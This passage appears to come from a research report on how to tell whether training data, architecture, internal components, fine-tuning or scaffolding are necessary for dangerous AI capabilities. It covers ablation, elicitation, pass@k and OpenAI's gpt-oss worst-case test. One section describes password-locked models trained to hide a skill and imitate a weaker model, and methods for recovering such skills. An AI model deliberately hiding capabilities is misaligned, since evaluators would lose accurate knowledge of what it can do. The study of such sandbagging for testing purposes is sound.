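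Results on larger models are mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In their own small models, the methods were good at finding sentences that taught certain points of grammar but poor at finding those that stated a fact. For one model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both halves.

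*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise notes recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of changing the data. Still, in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), removing the sentences that seemed most influential for a point of grammar hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The retraining checks took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Attribution is therefore a reasonable way to choose which data to remove in an experiment, but a poor substitute for removing the data and retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on attribution could lead to unwarranted blame, which would be a serious problem in court.

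### Ordinary data that supports a dangerous skill

Some of the data that contributes to a dangerous capability is harmless. Ordinary computer code, for example, helps a model learn to attack computers. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of a skill that is highly valuable for legitimate work but can be misused. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar effect in grammar, where a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself".

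The scores in this table are invented, but they show the difficulty.

| Data removed | Test of attacking computers | Test of ordinary programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 |
| Articles about breaking into computers | 48 | 79 |
| All code | 5 | 8 |

If the threshold for a dangerous capability is 50, both the articles and the code are necessary. A developer would probably remove the articles, since that lowers the ordinary programming score by only one point, while removing the code would ruin the product. If the threshold is 40, the articles are no longer necessary, and only removing the code would eliminate the capability. In the three-component system, the code belongs to B, the general competence that we assumed would stay intact when a developer removed D.

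Methods that score individual documents will tend to miss the contribution of code. A dataset may contain many millions of code files, and removing any one of them changes almost nothing. A rare article about a particular attack can easily score higher than any of these files, even though the code as a whole contributes far more. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing or scoring all the code as one group.

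Filtering may work better for biology than for attacking computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. Filtering has worked less well against toxic language, which a model can produce without specialist knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. Attacking computers requires specialist knowledge, such as the details of known flaws, and general programming skill. Filtering can reduce the knowledge, but a model that programs well may be able to work out some of it from the code it is attacking.

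*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way to avoid training a second model. During training, the method directs what the model learns from labeled text into a chosen set of weights, which developers can later delete. One training run therefore produces versions with and without that knowledge. The researchers tested the method only on very small models, with Spanish and biology from Wikipedia as the unwanted knowledge. They expect it, like filtering, to be less effective when a user supplies the missing information. The method would not solve the problem of ordinary code either, because deleting the weights that hold a model's programming skill would leave the model unable to program.

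## Architecture, compute and the model's internal parts

Developers can leave a body of text out of training, but they cannot train a model without an architecture or compute. Researchers instead train one model with the design in question and another with a different design or a smaller compute budget, then compare the two. This shows whether developers needed that design to produce a capability, but not whether the finished model relies on a particular internal part. A model may lose a capability when one of its parts is removed, even if a model with a different design could have had that capability without the part.

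### Training different architectures on the same data

Before the transformer, the usual architecture for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed amount of memory. A transformer can use every earlier token directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both architectures on the same web text, tuned the learning rate for each, and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well.

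They express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given loss and the new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. No single change to a small transformer with 3.6 million weights gave a gain as large as 2.

| Change to the transformer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of marking word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
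| Normalizing the signal before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Simpler normalization (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |
| Different optimizer (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |

The individual gains for everything except the optimizer multiply to 3.55, so a transformer without these changes should need 3.55 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues undid all the changes together, it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit each other. Removing one part at a time overstated what each contributed, as it did when we reversed the model and scaffold upgrades separately.

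Replacing the LSTM with a modern transformer brought a much larger gain, which grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The loss of both designs approaches a floor that no model can go below. According to the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the transformer's loss above that floor and about 14% of the LSTM's.

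Extending the curves to 2017 computing budgets gives a factor of about 77. At 2023 budgets, the factor is 352 even for an early version of the transformer. Both figures are long extrapolations from models with at most 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they counted made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023, but changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction moves that estimate to 485 or 35,860. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more certain than any particular multiple.

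### Necessary, or only cheaper?

If an LSTM can reach the same loss as a transformer with 29 times the compute, the transformer is more efficient but not necessary for reaching that loss. This distinction may not matter to a developer with a fixed budget. In the table, a transformer needs one unit of compute to reach a threshold and an LSTM needs 29.

| Budget | Transformer | LSTM | How the transformer looks |
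|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fail | fail | neither design has the capability |
| 10 | pass | fail | necessary |
| 50 | pass | pass | unnecessary |

Researchers can often test only whether an architecture is necessary at a given compute budget. Showing that an LSTM could reach the threshold might take hundreds of times as much compute as the transformer needed, and researchers would have to keep adding compute indefinitely to show that no LSTM ever could.

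The stronger claim would be true if the LSTM's performance levelled off before the threshold, because no compute budget would then be enough. The compute-equivalent gain would be undefined in that case. Gundlach and colleagues found no sign of this, since separate fits gave both designs about the same minimum loss. But their largest models were more than 200 times smaller than the ones O'Brien and colleagues filtered, and were trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether an LSTM could use a long document from a retrieval tool, which is harder for a design with fixed memory.

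As with scaffolds, a mathematical proof can sometimes show that a component is necessary when experiments can't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied in 1969 which functions particular neural networks could represent. For example, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, however long it trains. Adding a second layer removes this limit, so the proof shows that some extra structure is necessary, but not that it requires a specific architecture.

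A substitute may also perform poorly because it is poorly tuned. The LSTM's best loss was 6.5 when Gundlach and colleagues followed earlier advice to use dropout, which switches off some units at random during training, and 5.9 without it. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. The same problem arises when a system has to be adapted after a component is removed, but adapting to a new architecture can take the work of a whole research field.

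### Compute as a component

Developers can use better methods in place of more compute, so no fixed amount of compute is necessary for a capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in December 2026 with figures that companies usually keep secret. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

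Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they counted up to 2023 to changes whose value grows with compute. This is compatible with Kaplan's account, because a better method and more compute can interact. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its weights for each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If a company adopts the design and then scales up, the extra saving comes from the two changes together.

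Davidson recommends holding compute fixed to measure how much new methods add. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the old methods would need 10²⁶ to match the 2026 model. The new methods seem to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. If the company instead uses the new methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a factor of 2.5. The factor of 2.5 is the right one for predicting what better methods could do without more chips, while the factor of 3.3 is the right one for explaining how the company built its 2026 model.

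Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Some laws use a training compute threshold to decide which models to regulate. This works only if training below the threshold can't produce a dangerous capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, but better methods will presumably make that too high as well.

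Equal loss does not guarantee equal capability either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. An LSTM that matched a transformer's loss might still fail a dangerous task. A substitution experiment therefore has to give both models the same further training and then test the dangerous capability itself.

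### Ablating parts of a trained model

A trained transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, whose neurons process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, and the model turns the final total into a score for each possible next token.

To ablate a part, researchers first run the model on a prompt and record the score of its answer. They then run the same prompt again, overwrite the part's output, let the later layers respond, and compare the scores. The weights stay the same throughout. The researchers have to put something in place of the output, and there are three common choices:

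- **Zero:** they set the output to zero.
- **Mean:** they use the part's average output over many prompts.
- **Resampled:** they use the output that the part produced on a different prompt.

Suppose a head's output always lies between 9 and 11, and a later layer works properly only if it receives at least 8. Setting the output to zero disrupts that layer and can make the answer wrong, even if the head carried no information about the question. Replacing the output with its mean, 10, removes the information in its variation but leaves the later layer working. Resampling uses a value the head produced on another prompt, but a single value may resemble the original, so researchers need to average over several. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs any output from the head, while mean ablation and resampling test whether it needs the information in that output about this particular prompt.

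### When other parts compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a small drop after ablation can be misleading. They studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that it had to complete with a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared two quantities:

- The **direct effect** is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the answer, with every other layer held fixed.
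- The **total effect** is how far the score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

A layer's total effect is how much the score falls when the layer is ablated, so measuring it applies the but-for test to that layer. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer might also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer there directly added 10 points, for example, ablating it would lower the score by only about 3.

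This self-repair is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Part of it came from another attention layer, which added more to the score once the first was removed. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Almost all of that compensation came from the MLP layers, so much of the repair there was reduced suppression rather than a backup component taking over.

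McGrath and colleagues describe the backup with the equation y = x + f. In the intact model, x equals some value u, and f is 0. If x takes any other value, f becomes u.

| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| x set to zero | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Removing x doesn't change the answer, although x supplied all of it in the intact run. This is preemption, as in the system that searches only when its memory fails. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible part is the one that acts in the intact model or the ones that compensate when it is removed, and suggest using Halpern's work on actual causes to decide. As with the unused search tool, which part counts as responsible depends on whether the aim is to explain one answer or to remove the capability.

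Researchers had earlier found similar "backup heads" in a smaller model and suspected that training with dropout had made the model able to work with parts missing. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout and still compensated for missing parts. They suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would favor networks with backups, but they call this a conjecture.

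*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that layers also counteract each other when nothing has been removed. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the running total. The similarity between neighboring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, and reached −0.4 for some pairs, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and strengthened as training went on. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

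These corrections make ablation harder to interpret. If a layer adds 10 points and the next layer subtracts 3 in response, removing the first layer can also remove the correction. The score then falls by 7, which is the first layer's net contribution but understates what it added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern, so researchers can't assume that results from one model family apply to another.

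### Removing parts and restoring them

Researchers can look for backups with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run to another. To find the parts that help a model name the capital of France, for example, they could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save the output of every part.
2. Run it on "The capital of Italy is" and save those outputs too.
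3. Repeat one of the runs, replacing a single part's output with its output from the other run.
4. Check how the score for "Paris" changes.

Replacing a part's value in the French run with its value from the Italian run removes information, and is a form of resampled ablation. The reverse swap restores information and shows whether that part is enough to bring back "Paris", given everything else in the Italian run.

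Each direction detects a different arrangement of two parts. The answer needs both parts in an AND arrangement, while either part is enough in an OR arrangement.

| Arrangement | Remove one part from a working run | Restore one part to a failing run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | fails, so the part is detected | still fails, so the part is missed |
| OR | still works, so the part is missed | works, so the part is detected |

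Real models can mix the two arrangements. Suppose a capability requires head B and at least one of heads D and R. Removing one head at a time detects only B. Restoring one head to a run that lacks all three detects nothing, because no head is enough alone. To detect D and R, the researcher has to remove both while leaving B in place, then restore either one. The result of a restoring test therefore depends on which heads the failing run still contains.

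Restoring a part also can't show whether it helped produce the original answer or was an idle backup, since restoring either kind brings the answer back. Measuring each part's direct effect on the score in the intact run can help, as the log of searches did for the retrieval tool. A backup that added nothing to that score did not directly produce the original answer.

Testing every combination is even less practical here than with whole components, because a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads. McGrath and colleagues therefore worked with whole layers, although they thought layers were probably too coarse to capture everything that mattered.

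Many researchers instead divide a model's activity into features, patterns that seem to correspond to a recognizable idea, such as a city or a programming error. They usually find these by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's internal values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists duplicated features among the known failures of this method, along with features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Removing one of two duplicates may change nothing, so researchers should group similar features and remove each group together.

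## Fine-tuning: was the capability taught or brought out?

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it something new, or by bringing out an ability the base model already had but rarely used. Suppose a base model has learned the symptoms of a rare disease but responds to medical questions by writing more questions, because its training text contained many lists of them. A few dozen examples of questions followed by answers would get it to answer instead. If the model had never encountered the disease, the examples would also have to describe the disease.

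Whether fine-tuning taught a dangerous capability or brought it out affects what a developer can do about it. If fine-tuning taught the capability, the developer can withhold the fine-tuned model and the training examples. If the base model already had it, anyone who can fine-tune that model may be able to bring it out with little training, and a good prompt might be enough.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the training method doesn't determine whether a capability was taught or brought out. Training on examples written by a stronger model can teach things the base model would never produce, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can simply make the model's existing answers more frequent. They ask whether training expands the model's "accessible support", the set of behaviors it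 can practically produce with limited attempts and computing power. The limit matters because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so almost nothing is strictly impossible for it. Whether an ability was already there therefore depends on how many attempts and how much computing power are allowed. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has the ability for someone who can make thousands of attempts, but hardly for someone who can make only ten.

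### The cost of recovery

Researchers usually judge whether fine-tuning taught a capability or brought it out by how much training the model needs to reach full performance. If a little training on a little data is enough, the model probably had the capability already. Researchers also apply this test to "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, which suggests that it mostly hides knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted far more training than that.

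This criterion is hard to apply to a model that learns quickly. Suppose someone invents an operation today, a ★ b = 2a + b, and fine-tunes a model on three examples: 1 ★ 1 = 3, 2 ★ 5 = 9 and 4 ★ 3 = 11. A capable model might then get every other case right. It would have needed very little fine-tuning to reach full performance, but it can't have known a rule that did not exist when its developers trained it. It could already do arithmetic and spot patterns, and it learned the rule from the examples.

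One way to catch this is to check whether the fine-tuning examples contain what the test requires. A model can't learn a river's length from fifty questions that don't mention that river. If it then gives the right lengths for hundreds of other rivers, it must have learned them before fine-tuning. This check works for separate facts but not for the ★ rule, because a few examples are enough to determine the whole rule.

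A more general check is to give the same fine-tuning to a control model whose pretraining data excluded the subject. The table uses invented numbers to show how many examples each model needs to reach a threshold.

| | Model being tested | Control model | What fine-tuning did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge | 40 | 40,000 | brought it out |
| Easy new rule | 40 | 40 | taught it quickly |
| Difficult new skill | 40,000 | 40,000 | taught it slowly |

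Without the control, researchers can't tell whether fine-tuning brought out hidden knowledge or taught an easy new rule. Most fine-tuning studies omit it because it requires a separate pretraining run, which is expensive.

Fine-tuning can be slow to recover an ability the model already has if the examples are poor or the training settings are badly chosen. Slow recovery is therefore good evidence that the ability is absent only if the same procedure quickly recovers abilities that researchers know a model has.

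### Models that hide a skill on purpose

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to use a skill only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

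A few good demonstrations were often enough to unlock a hidden skill. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, including some behind different passwords. This is better evidence of elicitation than fast learning alone, since demonstrations of one skill contain little information about another. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could only score answers, but fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations. This makes it harder to test a model whose hidden skill exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations.

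*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used password-locked models to compare several methods of bringing out a hidden capability. Few-shot prompting puts worked examples in the prompt, prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer, and activation steering adds a pattern to the model's internal values as it runs. According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning worked best, few-shot prompting and prefilling worked reasonably well, and activation steering was not effective. A tester who had tried only steering could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the skill.

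The elicitation gap is the difference between the best score a system could reach and the score that testers obtain. Researchers can measure this gap in a locked model. If the model scores 80 with the password and testers reach only 65 without it, the gap is 15 points. Nobody knows the best score an ordinary model could reach. But locked models may be unusually easy to unlock, because the training that hid the skill was recent and changed the model fairly little.

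### How much information did the training supply?

Counting examples is a crude way to measure the cost of recovery, since one example may be far more informative than another. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure information in bits instead. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/4 needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits to record that answer, and a model that is certain needs none. For n training examples, the excess description length is

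EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits the model needs to encode answer i just before it is trained on that answer, and L is the average number the finished model needs to encode a new answer. The result estimates how much useful information the model learned from the examples.

For example, suppose a model trains on 100 questions with four options each and starts by guessing.

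| What happens during training | Bits for all 100 answers | 100 × L | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls from 2 bits to 0.2 after five questions | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Cost falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.2 | 110 | 20 | 90 |
| Answers are random, so cost stays at 2 bits | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Both successful models perform equally well after training, but one needed a tenth as much information as the other. The last row shows that the measure does not count training effort from which the model learns nothing.

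Elicitation and teaching also differ in how much each new example adds as the dataset grows. In elicitation, each example adds less than the one before, whereas in teaching, each can add more at first, because the model can't do the task well until it has learned most of the task's parts. If a task involves 50 equally common concepts, it takes about 225 random examples on average for all of them to appear. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, since a model that is merely learning the required format also improves quickly at first.

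They report these patterns in several families of models with 1 to 14 billion weights. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a later task required about 10 to 100 times less information. This intervention is stronger evidence than the patterns alone, because it shows that earlier knowledge reduces the information required. *Bits That Count* extends the findings to reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks, and concludes that a single example can sometimes bring out a large part of a model's best performance.

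Researchers can also limit how many weights fine-tuning may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. If each weight is a 16-bit number, 100 of them can store at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a body of specialist knowledge, so the base model must have supplied it. So small a change would fall below a legal threshold based on compute, such as the EU's one-third rule for modified models.

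Neither measure solves the problem of the fast learner, because the ★ rule also fits easily into 200 characters. They measure how much the fine-tuning had to add. That may be enough for someone worried about attackers with few resources, since a capability that needs little fine-tuning is a concern whether it was hidden or just easy to learn. Finding out whether a particular body of pretraining data was responsible still requires the control model. The EDL of a task also depends on the training algorithm, and Donoway and colleagues have not yet extended the theory to reinforcement learning.

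### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives models new abilities or makes them better at finding answers they could already produce.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An invented example with two problems shows how the training can raise one score and lower another.

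| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256).

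A model with hundreds of attempts might reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 problems that the original model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests. They have weaker evidence that the trained model's solutions were already typical of the original model, because that analysis used only two problems.

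The training method helps explain the result. The model attempts each problem several times, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include a correct answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that models lose their ability mainly on problems like these. Keeping the model close to its original behavior on those problems preserved the rare solutions, so the losses are avoidable.

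Making existing answers more likely can still look like creating an ability. Li and Liu use a standard formula for training that rewards good answers but penalizes moving away from the base model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 while wrong answers earn 0, training raises a correct answer's probability from 0.1% to about 96%. With the same settings, a correct answer that starts at one in a trillion remains practically unreachable. Some training runs omit the penalty, so the formula describes an ideal case.

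Several replies report gains that reweighting does not easily explain. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, found that longer training could uncover strategies that base models did not reach even with extensive sampling. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models acquire new skills by combining old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. The models then solved problems with more numbers and with arrangements of steps they had not practiced.

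*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* gives the most direct answer, because the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. They taught it a small system of rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded only correct final answers. The trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even when the pretrained model was given many more attempts. An alternative, fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, helped at first and then stalled.

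Training a model on separate skills doesn't always teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but it brought no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy. Training on combinations may help. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

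Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average across five models. They then added worked solutions from a teacher for 20 problems in each of three rounds, half of them just within the model's reach and half just beyond it, and followed each round with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models. By Li and Liu's definition, this training created an ability, because the models could solve problems that had been out of reach. But it used very few teacher solutions, which would usually suggest elicitation. The two criteria conflict because the models had most of the necessary skills but could not combine them.

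The replies are convincing evidence that reinforcement learning can build new abilities out of old ones, at least in controlled settings. But it is a slow way to teach a model missing facts. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, so a model would need up to a million attempts to guess a six-digit code. It would learn facts much faster if it could look them up during training. The experiments in the replies used fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the much larger training runs at leading companies.

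The definition of a dangerous task should include the number of attempts the user gets. In the two-problem example, the training is necessary to reach a threshold of 40% if the user gets one attempt, but unnecessary if the user gets 256. If the threshold is 60% and the user gets 256 attempts, the training removes the capability. Many attempts may be practical for someone writing an attack program, who can often check quickly whether it works, but someone who has to test each answer in a laboratory can make only a few.

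### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company tried to estimate how dangerous fine-tuning could make them. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain them, and OpenAI could not have recalled them after release. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with other open-weight models and with a leading OpenAI model whose weights were not public.

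*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Two already available open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed comparably. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

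What the study measures depends on the comparison.

| Compare the fine-tuned model with | To find out |
|---|---|
| Other open-weight models | what the release adds to what people can already download |
| A closed model already in use | whether it exceeds a level the company has already assessed |
| The same model before the extra training | what the extra training added |
| A filtered model given the same extra training | what the specialist pretraining text added |

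OpenAI wanted to decide whether to release gpt-oss, so comparing it with other models made sense. Comparing it with open-weight models estimates marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is available elsewhere. The comparison is fair only if the other models are fine-tuned equally well, since an attacker could retrain those too. If only gpt-oss were fine-tuned that well, the comparison would tend to overstate the risk added by its release.

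Similar scores don't show that fine-tuning was necessary, or that it taught gpt-oss anything. To show that it was necessary, researchers would have to find that the model fell below the threshold without the extra training, even with the same tools and the best available prompts. To tell whether fine-tuning taught the capability or brought it out, they would also need to measure how much training it takes to recover the capability, or use a control model.

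### When nobody has found the right prompt

Let F be fine-tuning that brings out a capability, and P a prompt that would do so without it. The rule is

capability = B and (F or P)

This has the same form as the rule for the three-component system. We knew that system contained both D and R, but here testers may not know whether a suitable P exists.

Suppose the threshold is 60, the base model scores 40 with the best prompt anyone has tried, and the fine-tuned model scores 75. Fine-tuning seems necessary. But if someone later writes a prompt that raises the base model's score to 65, fine-tuning will turn out to have been unnecessary, even though neither model has changed.

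A developer's test therefore gives a lower bound on what the base model can do without fine-tuning, so a score below the threshold doesn't prove that the model can't reach it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who similarly told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

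The less fine-tuning a capability takes, the less convincing the claim that fine-tuning was necessary. If 20 examples bring out a capability, putting the same examples in a prompt might work too. If the capability takes 100,000 examples containing facts the model lacks, a short prompt is unlikely to replace them, although a retrieval tool might.

Fine-tuning can also help testers judge what prompts might achieve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between prompting a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse requests, and fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task itself. If a model fine-tuned on good examples of the task still scores below the threshold, a prompt will probably not get it there either. We infer this from how well fine-tuning works on locked models, and the inference is weaker when testers lack good examples.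 Testers should therefore report how hard they tried instead of concluding that fine-tuning was necessary, which the experiment did not establish. For example, they could report that "no prompt found in 200 hours raised the score above 40", which other people can check and improve on.

Investigating a particular incident is simpler in one respect, because the NESS test applies only to conditions that actually existed, so a prompt that nobody wrote cannot belong to a sufficient set. If an attacker used a fine-tuned model, and the base model would not have responded to the attacker's actual prompts, the fine-tuning was a NESS cause of the harmful answer, whether it taught the capability or brought it out. It was also a but-for cause unless the attacker would have obtained the answer some other way. The distinction between teaching a capability and bringing it out still matters to a company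 deciding whether to withdraw the fine-tuned model. If the base model remains public and a few dozen examples restore the capability, withdrawing the fine-tuned version will delay a determined user only briefly.

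## Scaffolding: separating the agent software from the model

A scaffold can raise a system's score without changing the model. When a new system finds security flaws that older ones missed, its developer may have built a better model, a better scaffold or both. To separate the two, researchers can use a crossed design, in which they run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks.

Suppose company A's model scores 70 in A's scaffold, and company B's model scores 50 in B's scaffold. To explain the gap, we also need the scores for A's model in B's scaffold and B's model in A's scaffold. The numbers in the table are invented.

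| A's model in B's scaffold | B's model in A's scaffold | What explains the gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | the model |
| 50 | 70 | the scaffold |
| 60 | 60 | half the model, half the scaffold |
| 50 | 50 | the combination |

In the last row, A's model and A's scaffold are both necessary for a score above 50, because replacing either one removes the whole gain.

Public leaderboards rarely include the missing combinations of model and scaffold. Teams submit systems they built themselves, usually with a model and a scaffold chosen to suit each other, and testing every other pairing would be expensive. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyzed nine benchmarks from a leaderboard that runs models in more than one scaffold, but each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

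With so few scaffolds, a leaderboard can rank complete systems well and models badly. The paper rates each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it would hold up under new conditions. Complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding tasks helps only up to a limit:

reliability with unlimited tasks = V(model) / (V(model) + V(pair) / number of scaffolds)

V(model) is the variance between models. V(pair) measures how much one model's advantage over another changes from scaffold to scaffold. If the two are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with two scaffolds, however many tasks the benchmark has. With ten scaffolds, the limit is 0.91. For the benchmarks in the paper, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

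### How much of the difference belongs to the model?

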